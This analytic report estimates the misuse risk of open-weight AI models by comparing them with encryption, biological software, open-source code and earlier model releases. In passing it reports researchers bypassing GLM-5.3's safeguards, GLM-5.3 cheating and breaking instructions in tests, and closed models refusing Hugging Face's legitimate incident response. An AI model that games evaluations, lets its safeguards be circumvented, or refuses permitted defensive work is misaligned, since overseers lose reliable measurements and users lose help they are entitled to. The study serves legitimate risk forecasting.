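People wary of open release tend to cite pathogens and hacking tools. Its supporters more often cite encryption software, free scientific programs and open-source code, which all spread freely without obvious disaster. The evidence that they caused little harm is very uneven. US prosecutors have had to report one of the feared harms from encryption since 2001, but nobody seems to keep a public count of how often people misuse scientific software.

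### The dispute over encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages and files. US law at the time treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, and dropped the case in 1996.

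The controls did not keep PGP in the country, partly because they applied to software but not to printed books. *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Denning and Baugh, 1997) describes how dozens of volunteers scanned the source code of version 5.0 from a printed copy, after which the program was posted on a server in Norway.

Officials feared that encryption would make police lose evidence. In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, Freeh (1997), then director of the FBI, warned senators that widespread uncrackable encryption "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He wanted products to include "key recovery", under which a trusted company or agency would keep a copy of each key and give it to police who had legal authority. He based his forecast on the rapid growth of a problem that was still small. Encryption had frustrated 5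 of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2% to 7% of the total.

Denning and Baugh had just surveyed investigators, and most of the cases they heard about had not been stopped by encryption. Police got the key from the suspect, found it on a disk, guessed the password or relied on other evidence. They estimated that 250 to 500 American computer investigations a year involved encryption, and that the number was growing by 50% to 100% annually. Ten years of growth at those rates would multiply it by between 58 and 1,024, so the estimate was of little use for long-run forecasts. Their account of the mechanism was more useful. They expected the effect on police to depend on what companies built into popular products, because many criminals would use whatever came with the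 device rather than install anything extra.

The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. Under the rules described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country without a licence, usually after a single technical review. Anyone could post freely available source code online if they told the department where it was. Exports to seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism remained prohibited.

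### Twenty-five years of wiretap reports

Denning and Baugh had asked for better data, and a law passed in 2000 provided some by requiring prosecutors to report how many of their wiretaps encountered encryption and whether it kept them from reading the messages. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the totals each year. In 2001, 16 wiretaps encountered encryption, and it never kept investigators from reading the messages. The cryptographer Matt Blaze pointed out that the number of wiretaps blocked by encryption was still zero in 2010, although almost every mobile phone call was encrypted by then. That encryption protects a call only between the phone and the network, so police with a court order can listen at the phone company.

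The first failures to decrypt wiretapped communications appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012*, which lists four. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the 2015 figures to argue that officials were exaggerating. The figures in the Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2025* are very different.

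| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Unreadable because of encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,491 | 0 | 0% |
| 2010 | 3,194 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 486 | 28% |

In 2011, a forecaster could have cited ten years of official data as evidence that Freeh was wrong. The share then rose about a hundredfold between 2015 and 2025. Denning and Baugh's explanation fits the timing. WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016, and people who had never heard of PGP began using encryption that the phone company could not remove.

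The denominator also matters. The Administrative Office counted 533 unreadable wiretaps in 2024, more than in 2025, but they made up only about 23% of the roughly 2,300 wiretaps that courts authorised in 2024. The 28% figure for 2025 is too low because it is a share of all 1,735 of that year's wiretaps, including 329 for which prosecutors sent in no data. Including those 329 assumes that encryption caused no trouble in any of them. Excluding them raises the share to about 35%.

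In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, objects that the wiretap figures mislead because agents don't pursue a wiretap when they expect the suspect to use encryption. If she was right, the data also omit the most serious cases, but the FBI had no count of them. Wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, as we would expect if she was right, but the courts attribute the latest drop mostly to administrative causes, including a cleared backlog at the drug agency and government shutdowns.

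Freeh was therefore right that police would lose access to a large share of messages, though it happened many years later than he predicted. The evidence is much weaker for his larger claim that this would devastate their ability to fight crime. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3% more than the year before, even though the number of wiretaps fell by 24%. Arrest figures don't measure how many crimes went unsolved, but these do not look like the collapse he described.

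### Locked phones and criminal networks

The wiretap reports probably understate the problem, but the FBI's figure for locked phones overstated it. For about seven months, officials told Congress and the public that encryption had kept the bureau out of nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018) explains that the bureau had merged three databases and counted many phones more than once. The *Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000, which would make the official figure about four to eight times the true one. *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018) notes that officials gave no corrected number. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had cited the total while asking technology companies for help with access, so the bureau had little incentive to question a high number.

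EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for six months of service. French police began investigating it in 2017 because its phones kept turning up in operations against organised crime. At first they could count the phones but not read what was on them. In 2020 they got into the system through its servers in France. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), a press release from the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reports that investigators collected more than 115 million conversations from over 60,000 users. By June 2023, these had led to 6,558 arrests, the seizure of 103.5 tonnes of cocaine and close to €900 million in seized or frozen money.

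Anyone estimating the harm in 2019 from public records would have missed nearly all of this. But EncroChat did not necessarily cause it, since traffickers moved cocaine long before they had encrypted phones, and free apps offered comparable encryption. EncroChat also resembles a closed model more than an open one. Police could break in because one company ran the service from machines they could reach, and no such machine exists for PGP or for a model that people run on their own computers.

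### Concealment without capability

Encryption closely matches open-weight models on two features from the feature test, since nobody can recall it and it makes misuse harder to detect. But encryption only hides what people do and protects their data from thieves, so a trafficker who uses PGP still needs a supplier. A sufficiently capable model gives its user some of the skill that an attack requires, and this difference matters most for both forecast questions.

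Ransomware such as WannaCry is a partial exception, because there encryption is part of the weapon, but even WannaCry needed EternalBlue to spread.

The benefits also differ. Encryption protects bank transfers and medical records sent over the internet, and their owners don't have to do anything. To benefit from an open-weight model, a defender has to run it, read the results and fix the problems it finds. That encryption turned out well for society is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models will too.

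### Scientific programs and biological AI tools

Biologists have shared software for decades. BLAST, which finds known genetic sequences similar to a new one, dates from 1990. Other free programs, such as GROMACS, simulate how molecules move. In 2021, Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts the shape of a protein, and newer tools design proteins that do not exist in nature. These models help researchers develop drugs and vaccines. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes both these benefits and the risk that someone might use the same models to develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures.

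There is little evidence of actual misuse, but also little evidence that anyone has looked for it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, discusses misuse as a possibility and describes no past attack that relied on such a tool. However, it was written to identify emerging risks, not to search for incidents. A search would be difficult anyway, because running a downloaded program leaves no record with its developers, and the police would have to recover the computer and know what to look for.

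Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys AI models rather than the people who use them, and reports that only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards. The figure is 95% for the leading language models but 1.4% for biological models that are not language models. About 58% of all the models come with open code for running them and 46% with their training data, though open weights are less common. The low figure for safeguards does not measure danger, because many of these tools do nothing that would need a safeguard and some developers may have taken undocumented precautions.

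RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain produced a risk index for AI biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of 57 leading tools received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern about what they can do and how people could misuse them. Eight of the 13 are fully open source. The 23% share rated Red is not a rate of misuse, because a tool could receive that rating without anyone having misused it.

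Some of those abilities may also be less reliable than the rating suggests. RAND cites predicting viral mutations as an example of a function that malicious actors could exploit. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) found that large biological models still perform poorly on that task, and on any case that differs much from their training data. Experts described the period as one of refinement. One new design tool was about ten times faster than its predecessor, and its developers made it open source.

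### Agents that operate the tools

Whatever the true record of scientific software is, it comes from years when only trained people could use it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users have had to know how to choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare data, write small programs to connect tools, and interpret the output. These demands may have prevented most of the plotters in Binder's database, who generally lacked biological skills, from using the software.

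An AI agent is a model that can plan and carry out a series of steps using other software, and it can take over much of this work. The Forum points out that an agent can increase the risk just by making existing abilities available to people who could not use them before, even if it does not advance biology. The brief cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. Nikki Teran, a consultant who writes for NTI, says agents that write and run code have opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers.

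The brief calls its concerns preliminary and uses "may" in most of its claims about agents. It also describes a second risk, that agents will help experts design things they could not design alone. In a forecast, the first risk increases the number of people who might try to cause an epidemic, while the second increases how bad the worst attempt could be. Both still require laboratory work. The Forum lists the screening of DNA orders among the safeguards that would still matter, but doubts that restrictions inside individual tools will be enough.

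This complicates estimates of marginal risk. One group may publish a protein tool after deciding that only specialists could misuse it, and another may publish an open-weight model after finding that it contains too little biological knowledge to be dangerous on its own. Both assessments can be correct at first but become wrong once someone uses the model to run the tool. For Question B, the forecaster therefore has to estimate what a newly released model adds to the tools already in circulation.

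### The open letter and the 1980s

The letter that Microsoft published on July 24, 2026 makes the best-known case for treating open-weight models like open-source software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, change and share. It begins in the 1980s, when pioneers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and runs in the US military and federal agencies. The letter argues that the United States faces a similar choice about AI, and that open weights would spread the technology to more businesses, keep markets competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier.

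The letter makes two separate arguments about safety. The first is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. The second is that outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and help to fix them, just as open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still argues against a ban, on the grounds that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that nobody outside the company can see.

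*Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports about 25 signatories on the first day and connects the letter to a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign. He reads the letter as an attempt to head off US government limits on open weights.

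The 1980s are an odd precedent for that purpose. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) recounts that programmers shared code freely in the 1950s, and that the free software movement arose in the 1980s in reaction to companies that had stopped doing so. That dispute was over who should control software, not over whether strangers would use it to hurt people. The US government did try to stop the spread of encryption code, which it considered dangerous, but mostly in the 1990s. The letter could have cited that history in its favor, since the controls failed to contain PGP and the government abandoned most of them.

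Paris and colleagues also doubt that the benefits of open-source software carry over to open models, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, whereas anyone with a laptop can rebuild an open-source program from its code. They add that misuse is a central risk of open models but was a much smaller concern for traditional software.

### Log4Shell and xz

Shared inspection and repair is the strongest part of the comparison, and two cases show how well it works for ordinary code. Log4j is a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep records of what they do. In November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a flaw in it, later called Log4Shell, that let an outsider take control of a computer. The flaw had been in the public code since 2013. The volunteers who maintain Log4j produced a fix within weeks of the report, but it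 was incomplete and they had to issue several more.

Installing the fix took far longer, because many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j. In 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and thought attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. But it warned that there was no authoritative source on exploitation, since most reporting was voluntary and many organisations did not collect the information.

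The second case was a deliberate attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers and in early 2024 added a hidden way into computers that used it. In March, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning. The tampered version had reached test releases of several Linux systems, but almost none of the stable releases that companies rely on.

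A slow login, rather than a review of the code, alerted Freund to the problem. Supporters of openness can fairly say that he found the cause because he could examine the code, but the attacker had also got in because the project accepted help from strangers. Closed software is vulnerable to this kind of attack too. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a similar backdoor in a closed-source product from the American company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it before anyone noticed.

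Someone could tamper with an open-weight model in the same way and let thousands of companies build on it. The wording of Question A leaves unclear whether that would count as attackers using the model in a cyberattack. A forecaster should settle this before the window opens, because one reading requires a reference class of misused tools and the other requires one of sabotaged components.

### Repairing copies that people already have

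Fixing a flaw in open-source code takes four steps: somebody finds it, somebody changes the faulty lines, the project publishes a new version, and users install it. Open weights help with the first step, since outsiders can test a model as much as they like. The second is harder than with ordinary code because a model has no faulty line to correct. Developers have to train it further, then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken.

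The comparison fails for misuse at the last stage, when users install the fix. Companies that run Log4j want the fix because the flaw exposes them to attack, yet many were slow to install it. Someone who downloads a model to attack others has no reason to install an update that makes it less helpful to them, because they wanted the model for the very behavior the developer regards as a flaw. They can keep the old copy, or take the new one and undo the change.

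The comparison works much better for defects that hurt the model's own users, such as a hidden instruction planted by a saboteur or a tendency to write insecure code. Those users want the repair and will install it if they hear about it. The letter's argument about defenders is also sound in principle, because it concerns flaws in other people's software, which the owners can fix. Hugging Face, for example, benefited from using the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in. Neither point is a reason to expect people to remove a model's ability to help attackers.

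### Measured zeros and missing reports

None of the three classes yields a rate for either forecast question, but each can inform part of an estimate.

| Class | What its record can help estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | How long a free tool takes to reach ordinary criminals, and how much evidence private use hides | How often a new capability leads to an attack |
| Scientific software | How many capable tools are in circulation and how few have safeguards | How often people misuse them |
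| Open-source code | How quickly people find and fix flaws in shared components | How often people misuse a model that works as designed |

The classes also differ in what an absence of reported harm means. The wiretap total of zero for 2001 was a measurement, because a law defined what to count and which officials had to count it. Even so, it may have missed cases that agents never pursued, and it was a poor forecast for 2025. For Log4Shell, the review board had voluntary reports from some of the victims. For scientific software, there are neither official counts nor victim reports.

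The rule of three, which gave an upper bound on the risk of epidemics, assumes that someone would have noticed every case. Suppose instead that misuse occurs λ times a year on average and that each case has a probability *d* of becoming public. The chance of *n* years without a public case is *e*^(−λ*dn*), and the 95% upper bound on λ becomes

3 / (*d* × *n*).

If there are no known cases in 20 years and every case becomes public, the bound is 0.15 cases a year. It rises to 1.5 a year if one case in ten becomes public, and to 15 if one in a hundred does. Nobody has estimated *d*, the share of cases that become public, for the misuse of scientific software, so the lack of known cases does not give a usable bound. A failed attempt to design a pathogen on a private computer would be very easy to miss, and the same is true of most failed attempts to misuse an open-weight model.

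## The record of earlier open AI releases

Earlier open-weight models are the reference class most similar to a new open-weight model. Their releases also drew public warnings, so a forecaster can compare those warnings with what happened.

### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse such as fake news and spam. It published four versions, from smallest to largest. In November, on the day it released the largest, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could only apply to the smaller versions.

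One of the clearest misuses of GPT-2 that year was an experiment by Max Weiss, a Harvard student, who used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a government website, where they made up more than half of all comments, and later told the agency what he had done. GPT-2 could therefore do some of what OpenAI feared, but few people seem to have used it that way. OpenAI's warning was wrong about GPT-2 but mostly right about its successors. Machine-written text became common only after late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on a much stronger closed model.

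Warnings about images came true much sooner. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. A month later, the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked federal officials to respond because people were already using the model to make pornography, some of it depicting real people. By October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, had found nearly 3,000 illegal AI images on a single dark-web forum.

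The difference is probably because a sexual image does harm as soon as someone makes and shares it, while a propagandist with GPT-2 still had to find readers and persuade them.

### What the counts of sexual images measure

The figure most clearly tied to open release comes from the Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers reported in 2025 that almost 35,000 models for making pictures of particular people were available to download. These models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them targeted women. Users made them by modifying open image generators, which they could not have done without the weights. The researchers did not count the pictures made or the victims.

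The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Part of the increase may come from where the analysts looked.

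British children can also report sexual images of themselves. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* article, says children had made 420 reports of images they believed to be fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes such images as suspected AI "or otherwise manipulated", so some may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

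These counts do not separate open models from closed ones, and closed models can contribute a lot to them. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a closed model, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's developer then restricted the feature, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion.

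### Warnings about Llama, DeepSeek and gpt-oss

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model Llama to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta that people could use Llama for fraud, malware and harassment. Few public reports link specific cases of such misuse to Llama, but victims rarely learn which model a criminal used, so it is unclear from the record whether the warning was right.

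DeepSeek R1 followed in January 2025. Amodei said it had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information related to biological weapons, but that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet, though later ones might be. Nobody is known to have used R1 in a biological attack. Both Amodei and his critics would have predicted this, so it doesn't help show which of them is right.

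OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after testing how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Three weeks later, the security company ESET announced that it had found what it called the first AI-driven ransomware, running on the smaller gpt-oss model. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University and had attacked nobody. A forecaster who recorded the first headlines and never checked later reports would wrongly count it as a real attack.

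### Cyberattacks and fraud

A clear case of attackers using an open-weight model dates from July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder. The Chinese company Alibaba had released the model eight months earlier. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments consider part of Russian military intelligence. For that model, the first half of Question A resolves as yes. The case is a poor example of uplift, though, because the attackers could have written the commands into the program themselves. They also used a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut them off.

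Larger cases have involved closed models. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. It compares the breach with a 2025 campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets.

This does not show that attackers prefer closed models. Anthropic could report the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service, whereas nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private machine. Open models may already be helping attackers in ways that leave little trace. Risky.Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that they speed up the work of expert attackers, even though they cannot yet run a whole campaign unaided.

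For some of the newest attacks, it is unclear whether the attackers used an open or closed model. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where attackers compromised three servers in 13 minutes. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, describes thieves using six AI tools to collect passwords, keys and other secrets from more than 400 organisations. Attack tools can often work with either kind of model, so a forecaster cannot tell from a tool's name which kind was used and should record both cases as unresolved.

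Fraud losses are even harder to divide between open and closed models, and there is no reliable count of those due to open models. In 2023, criminals could buy access to WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that its seller said was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Its sale doesn't show how much money criminals stole with it. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. Someone on such a call cannot tell whether an open or a closed model produced the faces.

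### How far open models trail closed ones

Forecasters can use the frontier lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, to estimate how soon a danger seen in closed models will reach open ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, pairs each open model with a closed one that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

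The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The longer test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than an older model that was not at the frontier even when released. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

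The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model level with closed models from February 2026 on cyber tasks and from December 2025 overall. The lag also depends on the skill. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, from January 2026, that found it competitive with closed models only one or two months older on structured security tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws.

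Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model may not need the best model, if V4-Pro occasionally succeeds.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the strongest open model on cyber tasks in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests of the model, run just before its weights came out. In ExploitBench, a model must develop exploits for 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The other test used the simulated company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the exact scores for the American models.

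| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack, which it completed in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it a way in.

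Both results are imprecise. A model that fails all 41 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 7% on similar tasks, at the 95% confidence level. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built to be breakable, so real attacks should be harder. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

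Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks, and The Decoder suggests that its training data may explain why. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model, which would contain few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks. If this explanation is right, the gap came from Moonshot's training method, and another developer could close it quickly.

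### GLM-5.3 and the predictions about Mythos

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than three weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes an AI governance researcher in Beijing who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. OpenAI took almost nine months to fully release GPT-2, a far weaker model.

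Evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop exploits to be more than double its predecessor's. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model completed multi-stage attacks but also broke instructions in separate evaluations. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic likened the model to Claude Mythos Preview and reported getting past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells competing models, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

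This makes GLM-5.3 a test of a recent prediction. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects warnings from April about what would happen if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster". Lambert, who favours open models, argued in early autumn that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, little seemed to have changed. He inferred that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April.

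That inference is too strong. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the organisations in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos to look for flaws for more than four months, so withholding the model may partly explain the calm that Lambert observed. It is also unclear whether GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from Epoch AI that puts GLM-5.3 where closed models stood in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. By that measure, the prediction remains untested.

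Lambert had doubts by 30 October, after a run of critical flaws that people called "Black October" and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. He still expected software companies to muddle through. A theft that large would pass Question A's $1 billion threshold, but it would count only if public evidence emerged that the thieves used an open-weight model.

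### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Open models also help defenders. The best-documented example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), analysing the more than 17,000 events in the attack logs took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis also didn't require sending the stolen passwords in the logs outside the company.

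Hugging Face did not initially name the closed models it had tried before GLM-5.2. Fortune (2026), citing a later account, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The attackers were OpenAI's test agents, so the defenders used an open model against closed ones.

ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for defence in the near term for most countries and companies. It reasons that American developers give their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody compiling such a list can anticipate who will be attacked next. Hugging Face's experience supports part of this argument, but the company had unusually skilled staff and its own hardware. It also wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on closed models. Running a model also brings risks. *Hackers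 hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who take over poorly secured AI models and use them to steal credentials.

### Why recent releases look safer than they are

Harm takes time to appear and more time to trace. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know whether its attacker had used a closed or an open model. OpenAI answered that question five days later by disclosing its own role. Criminals do not make such disclosures, so in most cases the answer will take longer to find or will never be found.

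Past delays give a rough idea of the scale. The Internet Watch Foundation's findings came 14 months after Stable Diffusion's release, the Ukrainian report 8 months after Qwen2.5-Coder's, and the first reports of WormGPT about 25 months after GPT-J's. The average is about 16 months. Suppose that every release eventually leads to a documented misuse, and that the wait follows the same constant-rate pattern as Commey's substitutes. The chance that the misuse has come to light *t* months after release is then

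1 − *e*^(−*t*/16).

In early December 2026, gpt-oss had been out for 16 months, which gives a 63% chance that any eventual misuse would already be on record. Kimi K3 had been out for about four months, which gives 22%, and GLM-5.3 for about three, which gives 17%. Even if the two newer models were certain to be misused eventually, there would probably be no record of it yet. The real delays may be longer, because the average leaves out misuse that nobody has discovered yet.

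### How few releases remain

The record is also limited because earlier models were weaker. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 stalled on average at step 11 of 32. An intruder who stalls there does much less damage than one who finishes, so a small gain in ability can produce a large change in harm. Even many harmless releases of models that could not finish the attack are therefore weak evidence about a model that can.

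The models' weakness does not explain everything, though. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* describes researchers at the University of Toronto who used a free model from 2025 to help build a program that spread by itself through a test network. Since the model was good enough for a laboratory demonstration, either real networks are much harder to spread through or few attackers have tried.

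Twelve open language models illustrate how the capability limit changes the reference class: GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The example assumes that none of them contributed to an attack costing more than $1 billion in the first year after its release. The last column gives the highest chance per release of such a contribution that is compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level, counting only models whose first year is over.

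| Models counted | Releases | First year over | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12 | 7 | 35% |
| Roughly as capable as DeepSeek R1, or more | 8 | 3 | 63% |
| At least as capable as GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | 3 | 0 | None |
| Able to build complete exploits unaided | 1 | 0 | None |

By early December, the three strongest models had been available for a combined 13 months or so, which is too short to usefully limit estimates of how often rare events occur. The second row includes Kimi K2 Thinking, but CAISI found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model and behind the leading American ones, so even that row is weak evidence about GLM-5.3. The bounds also treat the releases as independent, although the same attackers and defenders were active throughout.

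## How much the estimate changes with the class

Depending on the reference class, a forecaster can put the chance of a harmful outcome well below 1% or close to 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the technologies, but much of it comes from whether people count per exploit or per year, which years and disputed cases they include, and whether they report the typical outcome or the average.

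### Both questions answered from every class

In the table, "measured" means somebody counted the outcome itself. "Inferred" means the number also depends on an assumption, such as a statistical convention or the belief that no case went unnoticed. "Unavailable" means the record gives no usable rate.

| Reference class | A: documented attack within a year | A: attack costing over $1 billion | B: human-caused epidemic, per year |
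|---|---|---|---|
| Single published exploits | 5–20% per flaw (measured) | 0.03% per exploit, or 25% per year (inferred) | Unavailable |
| Popular hacking toolkits | Close to 100% (inferred) | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Earlier open-weight models | 14% per release or more (inferred) | 0–35% per release (inferred) | Unavailable |
| Synthetic DNA | Unavailable | Unavailable | 0–13% for an attack of any size (inferred) |
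| Biological attacks | Unavailable | Unavailable | 0.008–0.3% (inferred) |
| Large epidemics since 1970 | Unavailable | Unavailable | 0.9–4.5% (inferred) |
| Gun files, encryption, scientific software, open-source code | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |

Only one of the 21 cells is a measurement, and no class provides an answer to both questions. The 14% for earlier models is one of the seven that have been out for at least a year. Only that one, Qwen2.5-Coder, had a clearly documented attack in its first year. The true share may be higher because nobody monitors private copies.

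The table leaves out the second half of Question B, how much open release adds to the risk, because no estimate is available for any row. Most of these technologies are not AI models, and the open-weight models most likely to matter for biology haven't been out long enough to provide one.

### Per exploit or per year

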